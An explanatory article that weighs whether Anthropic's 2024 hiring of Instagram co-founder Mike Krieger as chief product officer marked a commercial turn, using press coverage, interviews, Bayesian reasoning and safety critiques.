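# How Anthropic's 2024 hiring of Mike Krieger was read as a commercial turn

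## The appointment and the company Krieger joined

On 15 May 2024 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced that Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger would join as its first chief product officer (CPO). He would be in charge of what the company builds for its users. Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them, and competes with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At the time Anthropic had a reputation as the most cautious of the leading AI companies. Hiring an executive known for a mass-market photo-sharing app raised the question of whether it was making a commercial turn, from research towards selling products.

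### Anthropic before May 2024

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, resigned in late 2020 with six senior colleagues, and together they founded Anthropic in early 2021, according to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's May 2024 profile in TIME.

Accounts of why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI differ. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) gives the common version, that they worried OpenAI was putting the commercialization of its technology ahead of safety. Matuschak, in *Anthropic AI*, quotes a May 2021 Financial Times report of "differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei denied that he and his colleagues left because they disliked the Microsoft deal or commercialization. He had helped commercialize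 GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He said the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world in a way that was "cautious, straightforward, honest".

If the founders left OpenAI to get away from selling products, hiring a product chief three years later looks like a reversal, but much less so if they objected only to how OpenAI sold them. Amodei gave his version when Anthropic was already a large seller of AI, and it suits such a company. But it also fits at least one early document, the fundraising announcement of May 2021, which Matuschak also quotes. In it, Anthropic said it wanted to make fundamental research advances and then "deploy these systems in a way that benefits people". The sentence shows that the founders never planned a pure research laboratory, although deploying a system is not the same as selling it.

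They organised the company in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding papers. Its directors may weigh that purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct alongside returns to shareholders. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, said in TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* that this would make it harder for shareholders to sue a board that put safety ahead of profit. However, he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that did the opposite. The legal form gives directors "a flexibility, not a mandate", he said. Anthropic used firmer language in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public, describing itself as "required to balance" shareholders' money, the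 interests of those it affects and its public purpose. The two descriptions are compatible, because the directors have to weigh the purpose but, by Israel's account, the public cannot make them give it any particular weight.

Willison (2026) quotes two wordings of Anthropic's purpose from its certificates of incorporation, neither of which rules out selling products. The 2021 certificate commits the company to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and later versions replace that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

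In 2023 the company added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic but choose some of its directors. In May 2024 they chose one of the five directors, and they were due to choose two from July and three from November. A large enough majority of stockholders can rewrite the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders saw safety and profit as going hand in hand, and that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technical development and commercialization. They published this in October 2023, more than six months before Krieger arrived, so the belief that Anthropic needed commercial success predated him.

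The best-known evidence on the other side is Amodei's decision in the summer of 2022 to keep testing the first Claude internally instead of releasing it. Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, had finished training the model. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety took the delay as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money, and that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars.

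By May 2024 Anthropic had launched three generations of Claude, raised more than $7 billion and grown to around 500 employees. Amodei told Perrigo that training Claude 3, the generation released that March, had cost between $30 million and $300 million, and that he expected the most advanced models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. Perrigo thought the company might find such sums by selling Claude more aggressively, or by getting more money from big technology companies or from government.

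### The announcement

Anthropic put Krieger in charge of all its product engineering, product management and product design. The press release, quoted by NBC Washington, said he would lead this work as the company tried to "expand our suite of enterprise applications and bring Claude to a wider audience". Enterprise applications are products for businesses, which buy Claude for their staff or build their own software on it. "A wider audience" is vaguer and could mean people using Claude at home or more businesses.

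Amodei said Krieger's background in intuitive products would be invaluable as Anthropic created "new ways for people to interact with Claude, particularly in the workplace". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Adds Instagram Co-Founder Mike Krieger as Chief Product Officer* quotes this remark and Krieger's statement for the release. Krieger said he was thrilled to help "design and scale transformative products like Claude", and credited Anthropic with the "talent, principles and technology" to realize AI's potential for good.

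He wrote more freely on X the same day. In the passage Gruber (2024) quoted on his blog, Krieger said that Anthropic's research was at the forefront of AI and that, "when paired with thoughtful product development", it could improve "how people and companies get their work done". Having started two companies, he was also excited that Claude, with the right product features, could let more people innovate faster and at lower cost. The Hindu quoted another part of the announcement, in which he praised the team's talent, empathy and pragmatism.

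Krieger described the purpose of the job most plainly in his post. He took the research as given and proposed to add the products. He mentioned neither ChatGPT nor a mass audience in these passages, and he had mostly work uses in mind. An appointment notice is a poor guide to strategy, since a company chooses its words for customers and investors as much as for anyone else. But any reading of the hire as a bid for the general public has to rest on Krieger's past rather than on what he or Amodei said.

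Krieger had worked mostly on consumer apps. He was Instagram's chief technology officer until 2018, and by Anthropic's account he helped it grow to more than a billion users and built an engineering team of more than 450 people. With Kevin Systrom, Instagram's other co-founder, he then made Artifact, an app that used AI to pick news stories for each reader. They launched it in early 2023, announced within a year that it would close, and sold it to Yahoo in April 2024, a month before Anthropic announced Krieger's appointment.

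Instagram's billion users made it a consumer success, which explains why its name led the coverage. Krieger's experience building an engineering team of 450 was as useful to a company selling to businesses as to one selling to consumers, and it was closer to what Anthropic lacked. When he arrived, Anthropic's product and engineering organisation had only about 30 people, according to Sources' *Anthropic's hunt to find the next Claude Code*, an article on a later interview with him. That was about one in seventeen of the roughly 500 employees Perrigo counted that month.

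### Products and hires in the same month

Anthropic had already begun a serious sales effort before it announced Krieger's appointment. On 1 May it launched its first smartphone app, for the iPhone, and a subscription for businesses. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Team plan and iOS app*, the app was free to all Claude users, synced their chats with the website and accepted photos, while the Team plan cost $30 per user per month and gave a company higher usage limits, a shared workspace and tools for managing its users and billing. Silicon UK's *Anthropic Launches Enterprise-Focused Claude, Plus iPhone App* adds that a customer had to buy at least five seats and that OpenAI charged the same rate for its business plan.

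Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told CNBC that the Team plan had been in development over the previous few quarters. Between 30 and 50 customers in fields such as technology, finance, law and health care had tried it, according to CNBC's story, which NBC Washington carried. Anthropic therefore started work on its first big business subscription well before it had a CPO, and Krieger inherited both the plan and the app.

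On 13 May Anthropic opened the Claude website, the app and the Team plan to customers in Europe, where software developers had been able to build on its models since earlier in the year. OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on the same day. Krieger's appointment came two days later, when the press was already comparing the two companies. It was almost certainly not a response to GPT-4o, because recruiting a senior executive takes longer than two days.

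Anthropic (2024) made another senior appointment that month, naming Krishna Rao as chief financial officer on 21 May. Rao came from the same post at Fanatics Commerce, and earlier, at Airbnb, had played a key part in raising more than $10 billion, including through the company's initial public offering. The announcement was more openly commercial than the one about Krieger, with references to "strong enterprise momentum" and international expansion, and Daniela Amodei looked forward to "our next phase of growth". Rao's appointment is at least as good evidence of a commercial turn as Krieger's, but it attracted far less attention, perhaps because Fanatics Commerce is less well known than Instagram.

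A week after Rao's appointment, Anthropic gained a prominent safety researcher. Jan Leike had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to keep future, very powerful AI under control. He resigned in the middle of May, complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and on 28 May he announced that he had moved to Anthropic. His new team would work on ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and on having AI do part of the safety research. Lazzaro remarked that the job sounded almost identical to his old one. Leike's complaint was about OpenAI and should not be read as a comment on Krieger. But his move does show that a researcher who had just left one company over products was willing to join another two weeks after it had hired a product chief.

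The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the task of protecting the company's public purpose. On 29 May Anthropic announced that they had elected their first director, Jay Kreps, the co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent.

Anthropic was growing very quickly at the time. Amodei later estimated on the Lex Fridman Podcast that its staff went from 300 to 800 in the first seven or eight months of 2024, though he asked not to be held to the exact numbers. Around the time of the Krieger announcement, the company also posted a tool for writing better prompts, reflections on its Responsible Scaling Policy (its own rules tying the training and release of stronger models to safety tests and safeguards) and a research paper on what goes on inside a language model. The headcounts from that spring do not show whether the product department was growing alongside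 the research department or at its expense.

### Three claims in one phrase

"Commercial turn" can mean at least three things, and a person may accept one of them and reject the others.

The mildest reading is that Anthropic was moving from mainly building models to also building products around them. Job titles, staff numbers and launches are enough to settle this product claim, and the evidence from May 2024 already largely supports it. Anthropic had its first CPO, its first app, its first large business subscription and a product staff of 30 that was plainly too small for all of it. It remains unclear how much of the change was Krieger's doing, since the launches came before he joined.

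The consumer claim is that Anthropic was going after the mass market for personal AI assistants, where ChatGPT led. A new product department does not establish this, because a company can build products solely for businesses. Establishing it requires evidence of which features Anthropic built first, whom it built them for, and how its revenue was split between individuals and businesses.

The serious claim is that commercial aims were starting to outweigh safety in Anthropic's decisions. Launches and revenue are not enough to support it, because the founders had always argued that selling Claude would pay for safety work and give it influence. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market early gives a company a clear economic advantage, while every extra week of testing gives its safety researchers more confidence, and that the two are "at least theoretically in tension". Supporting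 the safety claim would require examples of Anthropic facing that choice and taking the commercial side, such as cutting a test short or loosening one of its own rules because it stood in the way of a release.

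## Consumer market or workplace: how the press read the hire

Reporters covering the appointment had little information beyond Anthropic's press release and Krieger's career. His career suggested that Anthropic wanted a mass audience like ChatGPT's, while the release mentioned the workplace. Few reporters ruled out either market, but they differed in which they put first.

### The case for a consumer push

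VentureBeat went furthest, quoting Anthropic on Instagram's billion users and concluding that the company "has dreams of achieving a similar scale". The article treated the hire as a move in a fight with OpenAI. It said Claude 3 Opus had briefly been the most powerful general-purpose language model in the world, before OpenAI released an updated GPT-4 Turbo and, in the week of the hire, GPT-4o, both of which beat Claude 3 on most benchmarks. Google was also holding its I/O developer conference that week, and VentureBeat described Anthropic as "once again on the defensive". Alex Albert, of Anthropic's developer relations team, compared the mood inside the company to the training montage in Rocky II.

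The press release's remark about Instagram's scale is weak evidence that Anthropic planned to focus on consumers, because a company that hires an Instagram founder will mention the app's users whatever it plans to sell.

CNBC, in a story carried by NBC Washington, reported that a year earlier Anthropic had only just released its first chatbot, with no consumer access, and that Claude now competed with ChatGPT among both businesses and individuals. It more cautiously described the hire as "likely meant to further that competition". BGR said Claude had yet to take off as ChatGPT had, and asked whether Krieger could help create "a consumer and business product" to rival those of Microsoft, Google and Apple. Mc Gowran (2024), in *Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger joins OpenAI rival Anthropic*, linked his arrival to the growth of Claude's audience after its European launch.

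A better case for the consumer claim is that Anthropic already had consumer products but lacked a large audience for them. It sold individuals a subscription, Claude Pro, for $20 a month. Its free iPhone app was two weeks old, and it planned another for Android. Anthropic reported that early testers liked the iPhone app for brainstorming on the go, getting quick answers and analyzing scenes, much as people used ChatGPT. Krieger was one of very few people who had built a mobile app that a billion people used. For a strategy aimed at businesses, an executive who had spent years selling software to companies would have been the more obvious choice. Anthropic instead chose Krieger, whose two companies had both made apps for the general public, at a time when OpenAI and Google were improving their own assistants week by week.

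### The case for the workplace

David Pierce of The Verge, in *Instagram’s co-founder is Anthropic’s new chief product officer* (2024), noted the phrase "particularly in the workplace" in Amodei's statement. To Pierce, it suggested that Krieger might look for ways to use Claude in business, "at least at first". This reading left room for a consumer push later.

Reuters only hinted at a connection between the hire and Anthropic's Team plan. Its report, which Gulf News ran as *Anthropic taps Instagram co-founder as product chief*, followed Amodei's remark by mentioning the plan, which Anthropic had launched "as it looks to grab corporate dollars". Reuters did not say that Anthropic had hired Krieger to sell the plan, and it also mentioned the wish to bring Claude to a wider audience. The trade site Voicebot was more definite. The full headline of its article, *Anthropic Taps Instagram Co-Founder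 for Chief Product Officer*, adds that the purpose was to expand services for enterprises. The article says that Krieger would work on some consumer ideas but also had a mandate from Anthropic's leadership to build tools for businesses.

Anthropic's launch announcement for the Team plan supports this reading better than anything the reporters cited. In it, the company promised three more features within weeks: citations from reliable sources so that users could check Claude's claims, connections to company data such as code and customer records, and a way for colleagues to work together on documents Claude had drafted. At least the last two were plainly for offices, and Anthropic gave no such list for the phone app, so the plans it had published before Krieger came were mostly for businesses.

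Pierce's article also supports the product claim. He thought Anthropic had spent several years mainly on its core technology and now seemed to understand "that it needs to turn all that tech into products", and he noted that its iPhone app had come long after its competitors'. Three months later, AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* gave a similar account of the whole industry, in which OpenAI and Anthropic had both concentrated on models and neglected products but were now changing. The essay does not rely on Krieger's appointment, so it supports the claim independently.

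People inside Anthropic have since given much the same account. Boris Cherny, who built its coding tool Claude Code, told Platformer that early on the company "didn't actually know if it wanted to build products at all". In *Anthropic's Mike Krieger wants to build AI products*, a September 2024 interview with The Verge, Krieger called the product efforts he had found "so nascent". At the time of the interview, just over 100 of the company's more than 700 employees worked on products. He compared Anthropic to a crab with one very big claw for research and a small one for product.

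### What a hire can show

The hire counts as evidence for one reading only if it would have been less likely under the other. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of the news if the claim is true, divided by its chance if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the news is.

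Suppose that in early May 2024 a reader gave the product claim a 50% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also, for illustration, that a company moving into products had a 60% chance of hiring an experienced product chief that spring, while a company that meant to go on mainly building models had a 10% chance, because it would have had little for such a person to do. The likelihood ratio is then 6, so the odds become 6 to 1 and the reader's confidence in the product claim rises to about 86%.

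The hire supports the consumer claim much less. Suppose the reader now takes for granted that Anthropic is building products, and gives even odds on whether it is going after the mass market or selling mainly to businesses. Either strategy needs a product chief, so hiring one has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change those odds. Krieger's consumer background shifts them slightly toward the mass market. If a company after the mass market would choose someone with that background 70% of the time, and a company selling mainly to businesses would do so 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.75 and confidence in the consumer claim rises from 50% to about 64%.

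But the reader also has Amodei's statement, which singled out the workplace. If the head of a company pursuing the mass market would do that 20% of the time, and the head of one selling to businesses 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is one third. Confidence in the consumer-market reading then drops to about 37%. On these figures, the statement is stronger evidence than Krieger's Instagram background.

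Someone who favours the consumer claim can fairly dispute the 40%. If a company selling to businesses would choose a consumer founder only 20% of the time, the reader ends at about 54%, roughly where they began. The result therefore depends heavily on how unusual it was for such a company to hire someone like Krieger.

OpenAI appointed its own CPO, Kevin Weil, on 10 June, less than four weeks after Anthropic announced Krieger. The Hindu reported that Weil had worked at Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI (2024) said it served hundreds of millions of consumers, millions of developers and some of the world's largest companies, and it named a chief financial officer at the same time, much as Anthropic had done in May. The two companies had audiences of very different sizes, but both chose product chiefs who had worked at Instagram. That suggests AI companies looked for such people at the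 big social networks whatever they meant to sell, although two cases are very few. Weil's appointment also fits the view that companies hire people from Instagram to reach consumers, because OpenAI had a very large consumer business.

Anthropic found Krieger through an old friend. Joel Lewenstein, its head of design, had been at Stanford with him, and the two had built their first iPhone apps together in 2007. In Lenny's Podcast's *Mike Krieger*, a 2025 interview with the product writer Lenny Rachitsky, Krieger recalled that Lewenstein contacted him as he was coming out of Artifact and told him that Anthropic was looking for a CPO. The company had therefore decided to hire a product chief before it approached Krieger, who happened to be free. It ended up with someone from a consumer background partly by chance, through a personal connection, so that background is a poorer guide to its plans.

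Krieger has also described his years at Instagram as useful for selling to businesses. In *Mike Krieger & Jesse Zhang* (2025), a conversation at an event held by Decagon, which Anthropic supplies with models, he said that Instagram had become a platform on which other businesses built themselves. He said the chance to do the same with Claude was one of the things that excited him about joining Anthropic. Many companies did come to depend on Instagram, though the point also suited a business audience.

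### Krieger's own answers

In March 2025, Alex Heath asked Krieger whether Anthropic was an enterprise company, a consumer company or both. Krieger replied in The Verge's *Anthropic’s plan to win the AI race* that he hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible, but that "the critical path isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now". He said Anthropic was focused more on helping people get work done than on entertainment. It would train the best models it could and sell developers access to them. It would also build agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, for particular kinds of work, beginning with Claude Code for programmers. He did not dismiss the consumer market, where he saw "a dramatic underbuilding" of AI products.

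Krieger also told Heath about reaching the public through other companies. In his third week at Anthropic, he began working with Amazon to put Claude behind a new version of its voice assistant, Alexa, and wrote a simple prototype himself. The project would bring Anthropic's model to Amazon's devices and customers. Krieger said he would love to power as many such products as possible. The "wider audience" in the press release could therefore have included people who would never open the Claude app.

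Rachitsky later asked him about ChatGPT's lead. Krieger accepted that most people would probably say ChatGPT if asked to name an AI company. He had learned from Instagram that consumer adoption was "lightning in a bottle", and he thought it unwise to build a whole strategy around finding another hit. "Everybody expected me to just go super, super hard on consumer", he said, but he had spent much of his time with financial firms, insurers and others building on Anthropic's models, and more recently with startups. He expected consumer applications to come in time. Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic’s CPO on what comes next* sums this up as Anthropic not "trying to beat ChatGPT at consumer mindshare", which is firmer than anything Krieger said in that exchange.

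Both interviews are weak evidence of what Anthropic planned in May 2024. By 2025 Krieger had spent a year seeing where Claude did well, and an executive whose product trails in one market has good reason to say the company chose to focus on the other. His remark to Rachitsky that a company should embrace "who you are and what you could be rather than who others are" sounds like a conclusion he reached on the job.

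Krieger's September 2024 interview with The Verge is more useful, because he gave it less than four months after Anthropic announced his appointment. He was already steering the company towards products for work. He said that Claude was not the biggest chat product and that an outside company would struggle to displace the assistants Apple and Google built into their phones. He did not want to make a "Siri plus plus". He was more excited about products close to people's work, which he said was "why I lean us heavier into helping people get things done". He also had no near-term plans for a search product, though OpenAI was testing one.

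Krieger also had a commercial argument. When the interviewer asked which products could justify the more than $7 billion investors had put into Anthropic, he described a Claude that a company could trust to work on its own, like a colleague. He thought customers would pay much more for that than $20 a month. Anthropic was about to launch Claude for Enterprise, with the sign-in controls and audit logs that large companies expect. He still believed a consumer AI business could reach that size without its product being built into a phone, and he mentioned ChatGPT's place near the top of Apple's App Store.

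This rules out the account that Anthropic hired Krieger to pursue consumers, failed, and turned to businesses in 2025. It does not show that the company had decided to focus on the workplace before he joined. Krieger spoke of steering Anthropic that way himself, so he may have made the choice over the summer. Cherny told Platformer that the company's focus had for a while been "enterprise, coding, and safety", which suggests an older plan, but he said this in 2026, looking back.

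ChatGPT's large lead with the public was already clear when Anthropic hired Krieger, so a plan from May 2024 could have been a response to losing the consumer market. Anthropic most likely planned to sell to workplaces first and welcome any consumers who came along, which is close to what Pierce guessed at the time. Krieger's "right now" also turned out to be accurate, since Anthropic had staff improving Claude's answers to personal questions by late 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026).

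## Whether a product chief threatened a safety company

AI safety writers published very little about Krieger's appointment itself. Lazzaro's 30 May 2024 column covered a related subject, the competition for AI researchers, but did not mention Krieger.

OpenAI probably drew most of the attention, and a new executive at Anthropic was minor news by comparison. That month OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team that Leike had co-led. The public also learned that it had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it. Helen Toner, a former board member, said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

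Later critiques of Anthropic from within the safety movement have paid little attention to Krieger either. They deal mostly with its models, lobbying, board and military contracts. The argument below is therefore about the company in general. It can be applied to the hire, but the critics did not make it in response to him.

### How selling products could weaken safety

Waiting is more expensive for a company that sells products, because it has customers who expect improvements, revenue targets to meet, and rivals who will take its customers if it is late. In a hypothetical case where a new model would add $520 million a year to sales, each week of delay costs about $10 million. If the business grows tenfold, a week costs $100 million, so the pressure to release grows even if everyone at the company cares about safety as much as before. But a larger company can also better afford to lose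 a week, and it has more users to protect, which are both reasons to wait.

Critics also worry that a better Claude gives OpenAI and Google a reason to release their next models sooner, which leaves everyone less time to solve the safety problems. Anthropic could cause this harm even if it tested every release thoroughly.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes the pressure from inside Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. Zarkesh argues that good intentions can make the problem worse, because people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises for that purpose easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that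 might make Anthropic fall behind.

Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work on making models more powerful), then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see advancing it as desirable. Zarkesh also thinks this strategy gives the company a motive to distrust its competitors, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's own speed harder to justify.

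Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies yielding to competition. One is a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The other, which is closer to the product business, is Anthropic's decision to drop zero data retention, which it later reversed. Under zero data retention, Anthropic does not store what a customer sends to Claude. Businesses with confidential data value this, but it leaves a company with less to examine when looking for misuse. This is the sort of conflict one would expect if the critics were right, though it came more than two years after Anthropic hired Krieger.

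Most of the letter, however, is about competition over research, and a company could face that pressure without a product chief. Anthropic had taken a brief lead with Claude 3 Opus two months before it announced Krieger's appointment. Some critics trace the race further back, to Amodei's work at OpenAI on making GPT-2 and GPT-3 larger. If they are right, Krieger joined a race that was well under way, and his hiring could at most have made it harder for Anthropic to slow down.

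Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote in a letter quoted by Global News that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". His remark supports the idea that the company felt pressure to compromise its values, but it is too general to be evidence against any one executive or launch.

### The case for a commercial Anthropic

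In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, by restating the founders' argument that commercial success helps safety. Mowshowitz (2026) published the exchange with commentary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly. He said experience had taught him that this works far better when the company is at the frontier.

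Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done in the past year that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concerns. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team to design its own chips, and the comment "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the chips and the computing deals were ordinary business. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, and listed steps that had cost it money, including strict filters in its models against requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and not selling to companies based in China.

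Mowshowitz accepts that the steps on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to take several of them. The filters and the refusal to sell are still good evidence against the strongest form of the safety claim, because a company that put sales first would have avoided both if it could. They are weak evidence about Krieger, because both lists cover the year to October 2026 and he had given up the product job in January. None of Calvin's nine complaints concerns a product launch.

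Commercial incentives can also support safety through recruitment. Lazzaro reported that experienced AI researchers and engineers were getting pay packages of up to $10 million. Jan Leike's move to Anthropic suggested that a company's commitment to safety might matter to such people alongside pay. If so, Anthropic had a business reason to protect its reputation for safety, because losing it could drive away staff who were very expensive to replace. Its own researchers are also better placed than most customers to notice when it cuts a test short, so the need to keep their good opinion is a stronger safeguard.

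Business customers push for some kinds of caution. Krieger told The Verge in 2024 about one that had asked Claude to analyse a table of data. The customer did not trust Claude to do the sums itself and wanted it to write a program for the job instead. Anthropic then changed Claude to recognise such situations more often and explain its shortcomings. Caution served the customer in this case, but a firm that buys Claude to analyse spreadsheets has much less reason to pay for protection against biological weapons, since they would mainly harm other people.

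Krieger also said that if Anthropic's researchers all fell asleep for five years, he would still have five years of product work to do with their existing models. Product work can therefore make AI more useful without making the underlying models more powerful, which weakens the link between products and the race. At Anthropic, though, product work and research were closely connected. Krieger's department passed users' complaints back to the researchers, and a "labs" team of designers and engineers, set up just after he joined, built prototypes while research was still under way. Revenue from the products could also help pay for the next model.

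### Krieger's answer in September 2024

Krieger gave his fullest account of how safety and products fitted together in a September 2024 interview with Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, on the podcast Decoder. After Artifact, he had not wanted to start another company, but he wanted a job as close as possible to being a founder. Anthropic's product effort was young, which left him a lot to build. Daniela Amodei told him he felt like "the eighth cofounder that we never had", meaning the one for products. He acknowledged that she may have been trying to sell him on the job.

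Patel asked whether there were things Anthropic would refuse to do. Krieger said safety was "deeply" part of the company and told the story of Golden Gate Claude. In his second week, Anthropic's researchers published a paper on what happens inside its models. They had found a pattern of activity, called a feature, that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude behaved as if it were the bridge. When asked how it was, it might talk about the fog or say it was feeling "international orange", the bridge's colour.

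Someone suggested in the company's chat that they release this version to the public. Krieger and a few others agreed at once, because it was fun and would let people see what happens when researchers adjust a model's inner workings. Over the next 24 hours or so, the staff did the engineering, ran a set of safety tests, and put it on the website. They also considered harms specific to this model. People have killed themselves at the bridge, so the team checked that Claude would not encourage anyone to do the same. According to Krieger, everyone took it for granted that they would run the tests.

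Krieger said that at Instagram, shipping a week earlier, without every feature, had sometimes decided whether the company survived. He still felt that urgency at Anthropic when a model was ready, but he said his colleagues did not treat the checks required by the Responsible Scaling Policy as an obstacle, because their attitude was "that's why this company exists". At one of his first all-staff meetings, a long-serving employee said it would be a good outcome if Anthropic succeeded in its mission but failed as a company. Krieger said he would never have heard this at Instagram.

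The remark shows that at least one employee put the mission first and felt free to say so in front of the whole company. It does not show what the executives would do if the mission conflicted with commercial success. An employee can accept the company's failure in principle, but executives have to pay staff and answer to investors.

### How disputes were settled

Patel then asked how Anthropic's structure worked, mentioning the public benefit corporation, the trust, the new product department and the safety culture. Krieger said that the researchers who study safety and alignment (making AI systems act as their makers intend) sat in the research department, and that a trust and safety team dealt with misuse of the finished products. He did not discuss the powers of the trust or the board, and he never said in the interview who would make the final decision if his department wanted to release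 a model and the safety researchers wanted to wait.

He did describe one launch that safety work had held up. Claude could make "artifacts", such as documents or small programs, and Anthropic wanted to let users publish them on the web. Krieger was keen to ship the feature, but he knew from nearly ten years at Instagram what can go wrong with shared content, and Anthropic had never had a product with a social side. The company delayed the launch until it had ways to report harmful artifacts, take them down and limit how far they spread.

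Krieger also explained how he liked to settle disagreements. Anthropic's staff wrote long documents about each decision, and he wanted them to build prototypes sooner to find out who was right. On the morning of the interview, he had been in a meeting about the next generation of models, where the choice was to make one ability very good at the expense of another. He was having those involved write down the trade-off, how they would know if they had chosen badly, and when they would revisit it, and then all sign the document.

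Testing prototypes with users is a sensible way to choose between features, because it quickly shows which design people prefer and mistakes are usually easy to correct. This method does not work for the risks that most worried Anthropic's founders, because a company cannot release a model to find out whether it helps people make weapons.

### When waiting costs more

Krieger called Golden Gate Claude a "trivial" example. It was a joke that stayed online for about two days. The checks were short because it was a modified version of a model Anthropic had already tested, and he said new models needed longer checks. No customer was waiting for it, and no rival was about to release anything similar. Staff tested even a joke, which is some evidence of a habit. But testing that takes less than a day is almost no evidence of what a company will do when testing takes months and its rivals are ahead.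 The delay to sharing artifacts is slightly better evidence, since Krieger wanted that feature out, but little money can have depended on it.

Both stories also concern familiar problems of running a website, such as self-harm and abusive posts. Krieger knew these problems well and compared them to the bullying filter that Instagram had to build alongside its comments. Safety critics of Anthropic worried more about models that could help cause mass deaths or escape human control, and about the race to build them, a race that Krieger's answers did not address.

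A harder test came in February 2025, about nine months after Krieger became product chief. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site drawing on a TIME investigation, reports that a trial indicated Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. Members of Anthropic's red team, who look for ways a model could do harm, spent hours going through the data and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

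This time Anthropic had a finished product to sell and strong competitors, and it still delayed the launch by ten days, which counts against the claim that hiring a product chief threatened safety. But the delay was short compared with the months for which it kept the first Claude from the public in 2022. The delay also doesn't show what Krieger himself thought, because he may have supported it or objected to it.

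### Krieger's remarks in 2026

By May 2026 Krieger had moved to Anthropic Labs, the company's team for experimental products. Alex Heath of Sources asked him about Mythos, a very capable model that Anthropic had not put on general release. Krieger rejected the idea that the company was holding it back for safety's sake. He said people at Anthropic believed they should be able to release a model of that class safely, "and the fact that we haven't yet is bad."

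The remark can sound like a product executive's impatience with caution, and Krieger certainly sounded more relaxed about waiting in his Decoder interview. But he said "safely", so he may have meant that Anthropic had failed to build good enough safeguards, which a safety researcher could also call bad. The difference would affect a release decision only if the safeguards were late, and Krieger did not say whether he would then release the model anyway.

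He spoke about safety in public again on 18 June, at a conference in San Francisco. According to Big Technology (2026), the podcast that organised the conference, the federal government had forced Anthropic a few days earlier to withdraw Mythos and another leading model, Fable. Alex Stamos, a former Meta security chief who spoke at the same event, argued that the recall made no technical sense, and it does not prove that Anthropic had released the models too soon.

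According to Big Technology's summary, Krieger insisted that Anthropic's safety warnings were "material rather than marketing". He was answering the suspicion that a company advertises a model's power by calling it dangerous. His statement is weak evidence, since an Anthropic executive would say the same whether or not it was true. A better test is whether the company gives up sales because of a warning, as it did for ten days with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

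## What Anthropic did after the hire

### The product department and Claude Code

Anthropic's product staff grew from about 30 when Krieger arrived to several hundred by autumn 2025, according to Sources. It was just over 100 in September 2024, when The Verge interviewed him. The company as a whole grew from fewer than 200 employees to about 2,300 in the two years to December 2025, according to *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, Kahn's (2025) profile for Fortune.

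Product staff therefore made up about 6% of the company in May 2024 and about 14% that September. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 people, their share in late 2025 was between 13% and 22%. The counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but they suggest that the share grew most in Krieger's first four months. After that, his department grew about as fast as the company, or somewhat faster. This supports the product claim, and because Krieger's job was to build the department, it is evidence about the hire as well as the company.

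Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff. It rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the S-1 prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, including the third-quarter results reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

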